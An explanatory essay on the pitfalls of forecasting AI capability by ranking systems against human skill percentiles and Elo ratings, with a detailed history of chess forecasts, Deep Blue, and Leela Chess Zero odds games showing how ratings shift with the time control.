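# Pitfalls of anchoring AI capability forecasts to human skill percentiles

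## How AI is measured against people, and how forecasts use the result

People often describe an AI system by how it would rank among humans. They might say that a chess program plays at grandmaster strength, a language model beats most candidates in a professional exam, or a program that reads medical images matches the average specialist. Forecasters use these comparisons to judge what AI can do now and to predict when it will do more. They have done so since the 1950s, when researchers first forecast when a computer would become world chess champion.

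Most of these descriptions are based on a percentile, a rating or an expert baseline. Each measures something different, and forecasters have to add assumptions to make a prediction from any of them.

### Percentiles, ratings and expert baselines

A percentile is the percentage of people in a comparison group who score below a given result. If a model outscores 900 of the 1,000 people who sat an exam, it is at the 90th percentile. The percentile depends on the comparison group. If 300 of the 1,000 passed and the model outscored 200 of them, the same answers put it at the 67th percentile among people who passed.

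Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised the best-known system for rating players. The US Chess Federation adopted it in 1960 and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) in 1970. An Elo rating is fitted to a player's results against rated opponents, so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the expected score between them. A program that takes about three quarters of the points against players rated near 1800 has a rating of about 2000.

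An expert baseline is the measured performance of qualified people on the same tasks the AI attempts. A common example is the expert score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Experts in the relevant fields average about 70%, while the strong models cited in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) score 85 to 88%.

Percentiles and ratings also divide the human range, from beginners to the best people at a task, in different ways. In July 2015, about 10,400 active players had a FIDE rating of 2200 or more. Moving from 2200 to 2300 took a player past 51% of that group, while moving from 2700 to 2800 took a player only from the 99.6th percentile to the 99.96th. Yet the two gains are equal in the Elo system, where a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64% of the points against them. A forecaster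 who plotted percentiles would see a steadily improving program climb quickly through the lower half of the group and then appear to stall near the top.

The usual problem with human baselines is that readers cannot tell who the people were or how they worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions they worked under. Few benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) come with that much detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that process images and text. Of these, 49 included a human baseline and one gave a time limit for the human participants.

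The choice of people matters as much as the test conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI, and recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample would presumably score well below experts on PhD-level science questions, so the same model could score far above the sample but below the experts.

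### The Elo formula and item response theory

For players A and B with ratings Ra and Rb, the Elo formula is:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

The expected score is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. If A is rated 2000 and B is rated 1800, the exponent is (1800 − 2000)/400 = −0.5, and 10^−0.5 is about 0.316, so A's expected score is 1/1.316, or about 76%. Over 100 games A should score about 76 points, for example with 76 wins and 24 losses, or with 52 wins and 48 draws.

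The Elo formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings. Adding 500 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so an Elo number has meaning only within the pool of players whose games produced it. In April 2018, the chess player Tatev Abrahamyan had a FIDE rating of 2366 and a US Chess Federation rating of 2473, and both were correct within their own pools.

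The same curve appears in educational testing. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. The simplest of them, the Rasch model, puts a question where Elo has an opponent. With θ for the test-taker's ability and d for the question's difficulty:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

*Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (Sigfrid, Fackle-Fornius and Miller, 2024) derives the Rasch model from the chess formula by rescaling the ratings. One unit on the Rasch scale equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points. A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If ability exceeds difficulty by 1.15 units, equivalent to a 200-point Elo lead, the chance is 76%. Related models add a parameter for how sharply a question separates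 strong from weak test-takers, and another for guessing, since someone who knows nothing will still get a quarter of four-option questions right on average.

Because the arithmetic is the same, researchers can compute Elo-style ratings for AI models without any human involvement. In *MathDuels*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 19 language models write mathematics problems for one another and treated each attempt as a match between a solver and a problem. They anchored the scale by setting one model's rating at 1500, so that rating isn't comparable to a chess club player's 1500 and doesn't show where the model would rank among human mathematicians.

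The Rasch model also assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for every test-taker, a strong assumption that matters a good deal for AI. A stronger student has better odds than a weaker one on each question, but if question 12 is harder than question 3 for one student, it is harder for all of them.

### From a score to a forecast

Suppose a model answers 85 of 100 questions correctly in an accountancy exam, beating 90% of last year's candidates. An observer concludes that the model has the ability of a strong newly qualified accountant, and a forecaster predicts that firms will hand their bookkeeping to such models within three years. This reasoning moves from a score to a percentile, then to a general level of ability, and then to a claim about other tasks or a later date.

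Specialists in educational testing have long broken such arguments into steps. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) describes a widely used scheme by the measurement theorist Michael Kane, in which anyone who uses a test score infers at least three things: that the scoring is sound, that the result would hold on similar questions, and that it extends to performance outside the test. The four-step chain in AI forecasting has much the same structure, with the comparison to people added.

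A score is useful only if the model would score about the same on fresh questions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that are together sufficient for this: the test questions are independent of the model, which rules out training on them; they are drawn independently from one population of questions; and there are enough of them. The number of questions is a constraint even with 100 of them, because a model with a true success rate of 85% will usually score between 78% and 92%. If candidates' scores are tightly bunched, that spread could cover a large range of percentiles.

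Converting the score of 85 to a 90th percentile requires a comparison group that suits the forecast and took the same test under the same conditions. If the candidates had three hours and no reference books, while the model had a search tool and no time limit, the percentile in effect compares results from two different exams.

Inferring a model's level of ability from its rank among people is more contentious. Test designers calibrate an exam on a particular human population and make assumptions about it. One, noted in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, is that candidates have not memorized large portions of the internet. The inference depends on measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same underlying ability have the same distribution of scores on each question, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers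 cannot read a model's score as a human trait until they have tested for this. They compare interpreting scores without this check to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which may produce a reading though the arm has no pulse.

The next step is to extend the result to other tasks. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes how vendors advertised AI legal-research tools as free of invented content because the tools retrieved real sources. A later evaluation found invented content in more than 17% of queries. Reynolds argues more broadly that several sound steps do not automatically make a sound chain. One study may establish that exam scores carry over to new exam questions, and another that accountants with an AI assistant make fewer mistakes. A forecaster can combine them to predict something about bookkeeping from the exam score only if the studies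 match in the system, the kind of case and the outcome they measured, or if other evidence bridges the difference.

Forecasting a date requires two further assumptions: that the system will keep moving along the human scale at a known pace, and that the tasks AI masters next will seem to people similar to those it has already mastered. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, collects cases where the second assumption failed. In an influential 2013 paper on how susceptible different jobs were to computerization, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that what computers could do ultimately depended on programmers writing rules for every contingency. Deep learning, in which programs learn from data, overturned that within a decade. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do, and it mentioned neither programming nor mathematics.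 Erdil still regards extrapolation as the more reliable method for tasks that AI already performs at some minimal level, but argues that it leads forecasters to expect too little on tasks that current systems cannot do at all.

If the exam scores of successive models have tracked the share of real bookkeeping jobs they complete, a forecaster can extend that relationship without deciding whether the models have an accountant's ability. Reynolds allows that a score can predict a limited outcome without measuring any single capability. The objection from measurement invariance is much weaker against such a forecast, but the forecaster needs records of the models' bookkeeping as well as their exam scores.

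### Why the chain works for people, and jagged capability

Employers and universities make much the same inference when they select applicants by exam results, and it works reasonably well because human skills correlate. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarizes later research showing that scores on different tests almost always correlate positively and that a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance. That factor also predicts job performance and educational attainment. Some psychologists think the factor is a real mental capacity, while others think that the tests draw on overlapping skills or that abilities strengthen one another as people develop. This dispute matters little for prediction as long as the correlation holds in the group being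 assessed.

Problems also have a consistent order of difficulty among people. Students learn a subject in roughly the same sequence, and the later parts build on the earlier ones, so someone who solves hard problems in a field can nearly always solve the easy ones. An examiner who sees a student solve a calculus problem correctly does not then test the student on fractions.

The scores of AI models also correlate with each other, at times more strongly than people's do. Krakauer found that one factor explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024. The figure fell to 64% among models released from September 2024, when systems that reason at length before answering arrived, though this group contained only four models. Some of the correlation arises because later models are better at everything. Even a very strong correlation among models implies only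 that a model ahead of its rivals on one test will probably be ahead on the next. It gives no reason to think that a model at the 90th percentile of people in one subject is near the 90th in another.

AI capability is jagged when its strengths and weaknesses do not follow the order in which people find tasks hard. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) traces the image of jaggedness to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI improved work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The mismatch can appear even in small puzzles. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) found that, of five kinds of puzzle, arithmetic puzzles took people the longest but took every model the least reasoning.

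Jaggedness leads observers to both overestimate and underestimate AI systems. Someone who sees a system solve a hard problem may assume it can solve all the easier ones, and someone who sees it fail at something a child can do may rule out hard tasks that it can perform. The human order of difficulty still has some use for AI. Romero and colleagues point to evidence that on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, people and models both fail more often as the problems get harder, provided that researchers find a good measure of difficulty.

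### Why forecasters use human anchors anyway

A raw benchmark score has no natural unit. A forecast of 85% on some test means little to anyone who does not know the test, and developers tend to replace a benchmark once models approach its ceiling. Ranking models against one another gives a rough unit, but the reference point moves with each release, whereas people change much more slowly. Romero and colleagues compare a human reference to horsepower, which James Watt used to express the power of very different machines in one familiar unit. They also note that policy-makers and the public have good intuitions about what people can and cannot do, and that anyone who asks when AI could take over a task has to compare AI with the people who now do that task.

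Human anchors also let forecasters pose questions with dates and checkable answers. A human-referenced milestone is a forecast target defined by human performance, such as beating the world champion or matching a radiologist. A 2020 question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when the first general AI system will be devised had drawn about 1,500 forecasters by early 2025. Another Metaculus definition of general AI includes scoring at the 75th percentile of that year's students on the math section of the SAT, the American college admission test, which was 600 points in 2016. The definition also limits how many SAT exams the system may have seen in training.

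Some milestones are harder to check than an SAT score. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, originally predicted the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Only the company could say for certain whether it had reached that point. To estimate when the milestone would arrive, the group used measurements from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long skilled people need for the coding tasks that AI can complete, so the forecast was at least in units of hours.

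## Chess as a milestone: forecasts from the 1950s to 1997

The defeat of the world chess champion has one of the longest records of dated forecasts of any AI milestone defined by human performance. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in a six-game match in New York in May 1997. Some forecasters missed the date by decades and others by a year. Apart from errors about the date, many people wrongly expected that a machine able to beat the champion would think much as people do, or would soon match them at most other things.

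### The ten-year forecasts

The AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made the best-known forecast in November 1957, in an address to American operations researchers. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Over the same period, they expected computers to prove an important new theorem and write music that critics would value, and most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

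Simon and Newell had little evidence for the date. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from the address, in which they warned that successful programs of this kind were still very few. They could point to a program that found proofs of theorems, one that played a fair game of checkers and several that knew the rudiments of chess. Nobody had a series of computer ratings to extrapolate, since the US Chess Federation had not yet adopted Elo's system. In *Robot* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec put the best programs at 800 in 1956 and just over 2700 in 1997. Reaching the 1997 rating in ten years would have required a gain of about 190 points a year, but the programs gained about 46.

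Simon later defended the forecast. Gobet reports in the obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)* that Simon considered 30 years instead of 10 a rather small error. Deep Blue's win actually came 40 years after the address, four times as long as forecast. In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions a highly successful exercise in futurology and said he would make them again.

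The second famous ten-year forecast led to a bet, recounted in *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982). In August 1968, David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, beat the AI researcher John McCarthy in a friendly game at a conference in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500, then worth $1,250, that McCarthy was wrong, and McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, took half each.

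Levy won the bet. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he saw no point in playing a formal match before 1977, because no program was good enough. In 1978 he played the program Chess 4.7 in Toronto. The Chess Programming Wiki records that he drew the first game, won the next two, lost the fourth and won the match. Levy was rated about 2380, and programs of that family did not pass 2000 until 1979, so the Elo formula predicted that the machine would score about 10% of the points. McCarthy and Michie's forecast was roughly a decade too early. In 1989 Levy lost all four games of a match against Deep Thought, which graduate students had built at Carnegie Mellon University.

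### Search and evaluation

Programs reached Levy's level, and later Kasparov's, by a method that no human player could use. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) describes how the method worked in Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue. The program generates every legal move, then every reply to each, and so on. One move by one side is called a ply. Where the search stops, an evaluation function scores the position on the pieces each side has left, their placement, the pawn structure and similar features. The program then works backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move, and plays the move with the best guaranteed outcome.

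Searching further ahead is difficult because a typical position offers about 38 moves, so each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by 38. Alpha-beta pruning cuts this factor to about six without changing the result. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees it a 3-point advantage. If it then tries a second move and finds a reply that cuts the advantage to 2, it can drop that move without checking the opponent's other replies, because the move is already worse than the first.

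Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in the three minutes that tournament play allowed for an average move. That is enough to search fewer than seven plies at 38 moves per position, but 13 plies at six moves per position. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts Kasparov's speed at two positions a second, or 360 in three minutes. Strong players manage with so few because they recognize patterns from years of study and consider only a handful of promising moves.

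Early chess programmers disagreed over whether machines should copy human reasoning. Hsu and colleagues describe an "emulation camp", which wanted programs to reason as people do, and an "engineering camp", which accepted any method that won games. The engineering camp took over in the 1970s, when it became clear that deeper search reliably improved play. Hsu and colleagues write that the computer "reaches the same ends by different means".

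Because programs played by different means than humans, they also made different mistakes. If a search stopped mid-exchange, a program could count a knight it had just captured and miss the recapture one ply later. It might then lose pawns and pieces in ways that even the weakest human players do not. Programmers reduced these errors by extending the search until the captures ended, but programs with a master's overall rating still had uneven skills.

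### Forecasts from ratings

By the 1970s programmers had found that each additional ply added about 200 rating points. Computer ratings therefore rose nearly linearly, because computer speed grew exponentially, search depth grows with the logarithm of speed, and rating grew in proportion to depth. Moravec estimates that the number of move sequences machines could explore rose ten-millionfold over forty years. If each ply multiplies the number of sequences by six, that increase allows nine extra plies, or 1,800 points, which is nearly the whole climb from 800 to 2700. The agreement is partly luck, since the gain per ply shrank at greater depths and better evaluation and opening libraries also added strength.

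Extending a straight line through chess programs' ratings could have given a good forecast of when they would reach Kasparov's level. In 1966 a program reached the standard of an average tournament player, a rating of about 1500, and in 1983 another passed 2200. A line through those two points rises 41 points a year and reaches 2800, about Kasparov's level, in 1997. A line through the dates when programs passed 2000 (1979) and 2400 (1988) also reaches 2800 in 1997. Other reasonable choices change the date slightly. Starting from 1979 and ending at Deep Thought's 2552 in 1990 gives 1995. Hsu and colleagues put Kasparov's record nearer 2900 on the American scale used for programs' ratings, and with that target the first two lines give 2000 and 1999. All these forecasts are far closer than Simon and Newell's, although a forecaster using this method would have started decades later.

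The inventor Ray Kurzweil reasoned similarly, from the growth of computing power and the search depth that champion-level play requires. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* credits his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines* with forecasting that a computer would defeat the champion by 1998.

Extrapolating from planned hardware was less accurate. Hsu and colleagues expected their next machine to be 1,000 times faster, which would let it search almost four plies deeper. They took this to be worth about 800 points, for a projected rating of 3400, up from roughly 2600, and thought the machine might beat Kasparov as soon as 1992. Deep Blue came five years later, searched 200 million positions a second instead of a billion, and still fell far short of the rating of over 3200 that the same points-per-ply rule implied for that speed. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*,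 notes that Moravec's chart puts it at 2700 to 2750. Tests with the program Belle had already shown diminishing returns beyond seven plies.

Hans Berliner, who led work on the rival machine Hitech, drew the opposite conclusion in the same year. His group's experiments suggested that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Deep Blue had both deep search and chess knowledge. It lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. A year later its speed had doubled, which added less than half a ply to its search depth, yet grandmasters saw a marked change in its play. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and Munakata attribute most of the improvement to knowledge, such as a larger opening library and evaluation weights that changed with the type of position. Berliner was right that knowledge mattered,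 but his pessimistic forecast depended on that knowledge staying fixed.

Experts who relied on their judgment of the game made worse forecasts than people who extrapolated trend lines. A 1984 panel could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Asked in January 1988 whether a computer could beat a grandmaster before 2000, Kasparov said "No way". Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster who commented on the 1997 match, had expected Kasparov to win it quite easily.

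| Forecast made | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Computer champion by 1967 | 1997, 30 years later |
| 1968 | McCarthy and Michie | A program beats Levy by 1978 | 1989, 11 years later |
| 1988 | Kasparov | No win over a grandmaster before 2000 | Wrong within ten months |
| 1990 | Hsu and colleagues | Champion beaten perhaps as soon as 1992 | 1997, five years later |
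| 1990 | Berliner's group | Deeper search alone will not suffice in any foreseeable time | 1997, with deeper search and more knowledge |
| 1990 | Kurzweil | Champion beaten by 1998 | 1997, one year early |

### Whether Deep Blue was the stronger player

Winning a match is an easy milestone to check, but six games are weak evidence of which player is stronger. A performance rating is the rating that would best explain one set of results. If Kasparov's strength was 2800, Deep Blue's 3.5 points out of six in 1997 give it a performance rating of about 2860. If one of its wins had been a loss, the figure would have been about 2740. Over the 1996 and 1997 matches together, Deep Blue scored 5.5 out of 12, a performance rating of about 2770. Levy (1997) compared earlier predictions with extrapolations of programs' speed and yearly gains, and placed Deep Blue among the world's top four players, with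 Kasparov, Karpov and Anand.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates superhuman play to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, above Kasparov's human record of 2851. The two ratings are only loosely comparable, because the list is based largely on games between programs, which Regan points out do not connect to the human rating system. Match results still support a similar date. In Regan's records, champions drew with programs in 2002 and 2003, the grandmaster Michael Adams lost to one 5.5–0.5 in 2005, and Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 in 2006. These were slow games, and programs do even better against people in faster ones.

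Programs became clearly stronger than every human player about nine years after the milestone. A forecast of 1997 would have been right for "beats the champion in a match" but too early for "superhuman chess."

### The belief that chess would bring general intelligence

Simon and Newell saw chess as part of a larger research effort. They thought they had the beginnings of a theory of heuristic problem solving, which uses rules of thumb where no efficient exact procedure exists. They wanted the theory to explain how people solve such problems and to let computers simulate the process, and they also used their theorem-proving program to predict how people would behave on the same problems. A champion chess program of this kind would have been strong evidence that researchers understood expert human thought. They also expected machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in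 a visible future."

Simon and Newell, like many others, treated chess, theorems and music as signs of progress along one path, though they didn't claim that a chess champion program could do everything else. Hsu and colleagues wrote in 1990 that many people thought a successful chess machine would prove either that thinking could be modeled or that chess did not involve thinking. Programs that could outplay masters without modeling their thinking undermined the first conclusion. They didn't establish the second either, since people still have to think when they play chess.

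Only Deep Blue's methods carried over to other tasks. Its evaluation function contained knowledge about pawns, and its search needed a game with fixed rules and a clear result. Simon and Munakata wrote in 1997 that computers matched experts in domains like chess but were still far behind people in complex everyday environments. Gobet reports that Simon was pleased that the forecast came true but disappointed that something close to brute force had done it. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov wrote that AI researchers, who had imagined a machine with human creativity and intuition, were also dismayed to get one that played like a machine.

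Elo ratings predict the results of chess games. They don't depend on how a player chooses moves, so they could measure a machine's results against people without measuring its other abilities. People need memory, planning and years of study to play chess well, so forecasters mistakenly treated it as a proxy for intelligence.

Moravec argued that the same match supported his wider forecast that machines would match more common skills as general-purpose computers grew faster. He estimated that Deep Blue's specialized processing power was about 3% of a human brain's, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with 3% efficiency. The argument is weak because nobody had measured that efficiency, so Moravec could have argued the same way if Deep Blue had needed 1% or 10%.

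### How long programs took to cross the human range

Chess also bears on forecasts of how long AI will take to go from the level of an ordinary person to that of the best. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues that this interval could be very short. The average person and Einstein have nearly the same brain, and the evolutionary distance between them is tiny compared with the distance from mouse to chimpanzee, though people tend to imagine all four spaced roughly evenly along a scale of intelligence. An AI that spent a decade getting from mouse to chimpanzee might then pass from average person to Einstein in a day.

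AI Impacts, a project that studies the history and future of AI, dates beginner-level chess programs to 1957 and superhuman ones to 2006, about 49 years later. The 1957 date is uncertain because it relies on Moravec's rating of 800, for which AI Impacts found no source. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that the same progress in Go took more than 30 years. Go programs were better than human beginners by 1987, and in May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. That match alone did not settle who was stronger. By October, a newer version was beating the May version in 89 games out of 100, so it would have been the favorite against Ke Jie if the May version could win more than about 11% of its games against him.

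Chess programs also showed no sudden change at the human level. They gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from then until July 2020, when the best program was rated 3558 on the Swedish list. They took decades to pass through the human range because it spans some 2,000 points.

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, had already used the pattern to argue against the idea that AI crosses the range of human skill quickly. Backgammon programs took about two decades to cross it, and machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to be moving through it gradually. Most of the fast cases Grace found were narrow or easy tasks, such as arithmetic.

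Scott Alexander, an essayist who had accepted Yudkowsky's argument, found these data hard to reconcile with it and considered several explanations. One was that brains did not evolve for chess, so most people use them very inefficiently at the board and a few use them well. The wide range would then be limited to artificial tasks. But driving relies on perception and movement, which brains did evolve for, and self-driving cars at the time seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers. Another explanation was that programs are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their average performance stays within the human range for years. Alexander also considered that Yudkowsky might be wrong, because if humans are far enough beyond other animals, even small relative differences between people could be large in absolute terms. He thought this would explain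 all the data very well, though he found it shocking that humans could be that far ahead.

Part of the disagreement is about whether the human range should include differences in training. A beginner may have learned the rules of chess last week, while Kasparov had studied for decades, and Simon's own research found that becoming an expert takes at least ten years. Yudkowsky compares brains, but the chess data also reflect practice. If everyone who had never played were tested, the range would be very narrow and very low. Both claims could therefore be true, since people's untrained capacities may be close together even though their trained performance varies widely.

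Looking only at professionals reduces the effect of training. The range from a new grandmaster, at 2500, to Kasparov's record is about 350 points. Deep Thought was rated 2552 in 1990, so programs took 7 years to cover that range if the endpoint is Deep Blue's match, or 16 if it is Rybka. Both periods are much shorter than 49 years but far longer than a day. Professionals also differ in how long and how well they have trained, so this comparison doesn't isolate talent either.

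### From board games to general systems

Grace argued in a 2015 essay that if each narrow skill moves gradually through the human range at its own time, a system that combines many of them should not improve much faster overall. That seems right for an average across skills. But if a job needs every skill at once, the last skill to develop can hold back useful performance, which may then jump once it does.

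Crossing times also depend on how quickly the inputs grow. Chess programs benefited from several decades of steadily faster hardware, and a field whose computing power or data grew more quickly could cover the same range in fewer years. Grace also suggested that human-like methods might gain more from extra computation than chess programs, which gained 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling of hardware. Grace made a rough calculation for brains from the correlation of about one third between brain size and intelligence. The standard deviation of brain size is about 10%, so a doubling is roughly seven standard deviations, which would correspond to about two standard deviations of intelligence. If intelligence accounts for half the variation in chess performance, that is worth about 300 Elo points. Grace called the correlations problematic, and going from differences of 10% to a doubling is a large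 extrapolation. If the figure were roughly right, an AI built on similar principles could cross the human range several times faster than chess programs did for the same growth in hardware.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* estimates that programs took 18 years to go from above-average to superhuman play in limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker. In ImageNet, a photo-labeling contest, going from beginner to superhuman took only four years, from 2013 to 2017. That was in large part because the endpoints were close together. "Beginner" meant about twice the human error rate and "superhuman" meant half of it, a far narrower span than the one between a chess novice and Kasparov.

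Finally, these estimates measure how long researchers took to improve the best program, and a single learning system can improve much faster. AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, trained only by playing against itself and passed through the entire human range of Go in one training run. Researchers had needed about half a century to find a method that could do this, counting from the first Go program in 1968. A forecaster who applies the 30-year crossing time to a new task assumes that the method still has to be found.

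## Ratings in chess and Go: how the clock and the opponent change them

An Elo rating predicts results against opponents similar to those a player has already faced, in games played under similar conditions. People who are strong in slow games are usually strong in fast ones, and people who beat most masters rarely lose to beginners, but neither pattern is safe to assume for programs. One chess program performed almost 600 points better in fast games than in slow ones, and a Go program stronger than any professional lost nearly every game to an opponent that amateurs could beat.

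### Chess without a rook

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that learned mainly by playing against itself. No human can compete with it from the normal starting position, so since late 2023 its volunteers have run versions that give odds, starting the game with one or more pieces missing. Ordinary programs assume that the opponent replies perfectly, in which case a side missing a rook loses whatever it plays. The odds versions exploit human mistakes instead. According to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, their training used a model of how people in general play, which helps them steer toward positions where people tend to go wrong.

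On November 29, 2025, 17 players at a club in Jerusalem faced the version of Leela Chess Zero that starts without a rook. The project's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games at a classical (slow) time control of 90 minutes per player plus 30 seconds a move. The event offered prize money for wins and draws so that people would play seriously. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. The article also covers 59 earlier games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, most of them blitz games with 3 minutes per player plus 2 seconds a move. Leela won 39 of those, drew 11 and lost 9.

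Both performance ratings follow from the Elo formula, solved for the rating difference. If p is the share of the points that a player scores, then:

lead over the opponents = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

In Jerusalem, Leela scored 22 points and its opponents scored 9. The base-10 logarithm of that ratio, 2.44, is 0.388, and multiplying by 400 gives a difference of 155 rating points.

| | Classical, 90 min + 30 s | Blitz, mostly 3 min + 2 s |
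|---|---|---|
| Opponents' average rating | 2166 | 2714 |
| Leela's points | 22 of 31 (71%) | 44.5 of 59 (75%) |
| Lead implied by the formula | 155 | 195 |
| Performance rating | 2321 | 2909 |

One program with the same handicap received both ratings. The lower is about the level of a FIDE Master, a title that requires 2300 and ranks well below grandmaster, while the higher, 2909, is above Kasparov's peak. If two people had these ratings, the 588-point gap would give the stronger one an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−588/400)), or about 97%.

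Chance explains only part of the gap. If the games were independent, results like those in Jerusalem would be consistent with a performance rating of about 2220 to 2460, and the blitz results with one of about 2830 to 3010. The two ranges are about 370 points apart.

The opponents are a bigger problem. Twelve of the 17 players in Jerusalem were between 12 and 23 years old, and the ratings of fast-improving young players tend to lag behind their strength. If the field was 90 points better than its ratings, Leela's classical performance rises by the same 90 points and the gap shrinks to about 500. The article gives that figure as the usual estimate of how much better people play at classical speed than at blitz, but it takes the larger, unadjusted gap as a sign that odds games widen the difference.

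Leela's performance also varied with its opponents' strength. Its settings assume an opponent good enough to score 50% at the odds, so it often allows an early draw by repetition when the human comes out of the opening well. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on. Leela performed at 2417 against the nine titled players, and the published figures imply about 2210 against everyone else. The second group played only 14 games, so chance may explain some of the difference.

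FIDE also keeps separate lists for classical and blitz chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports Leela's performance in a set of blitz games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. That performance was 2614 on FIDE's classical list, 2582 on FIDE's blitz list, 2860 on the chess site Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com. The two FIDE figures differ by just 32 points, so the choice of FIDE list probably explains little of the 588-point gap. A reader who mistook the Chess.com figure for a FIDE rating would place Leela above every human player, although the FIDE figures for the same games put it at the level of an ordinary grandmaster.

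Finally, Leela's opponents in casual online games may not play their best. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning stop playing or take on a harder challenge, and that people play worse because they copy the program's quick pace. It gives a rough guess that such effects inflate ratings estimated from those games by a couple of hundred points. Most of these biases make the gap larger than the clock alone would, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

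### What extra time is worth

Leela played at blitz speed in Jerusalem too, so only the humans benefited from the slower time control. Over 60 moves, a player gets five minutes in a blitz game at 3 minutes plus 2 seconds and two hours at 90 minutes plus 30 seconds, which is 24 times as long, or about 4.6 doublings. If the gap was 500 to 588 points, each doubling of human thinking time added roughly 110 to 130 points.

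A player who starts a rook ahead has a winning position and mainly needs to avoid errors for several dozen moves. Lichess scores each side's accuracy by comparing its moves with a strong program's choices. No human in Jerusalem won with an accuracy below 97%, and some lost with 90 to 92%. Leela won through complicated tactics that masters can usually see if they have the time, but in a blitz game they have a few seconds per move.

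The same pattern appeared when Leela gave up only a knight. In early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated the engine's performance on the Lichess scale at about 2800 in rapid games (5 minutes plus 5 seconds a move, or slower) and about 3000 in blitz. In bullet games, with one minute plus one second a move, it won 178 and drew 2 against players averaging 2560, a performance of about 3460 by the formula. The developers expected this because extra time helps the weaker side, which has the extra material, much more than the side giving odds. They concluded that any player strong enough to win at slow speeds has a "fair time control" at which the match would be even.

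Small changes to the clock can affect results. In the queen-for-knight challenge of 2026, the organizer, grandmaster Larry Kaufman, offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. At three minutes per player with no time added per move, or similar settings, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. Kaufman then added one second per move. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so this gave the humans a little over a minute on top of their three. Leela's performance was more than 100 points lower than at the faster settings, although the players had also had practice by then. Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize by 20 to 14 after a losing record on the first day.

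Ignoring the clock can also lead a forecaster to misread a trend. In February 2024 the developers expected the rook-odds version to perform at 2300 to 2500 FIDE in rapid games. In Jerusalem, 21 months later, it performed at 2321, but the players there had up to 12 times as long to think. A forecaster who compared only the two ratings could wrongly conclude that the program had made no progress.

### Kasparov in 1994, and chess by correspondence

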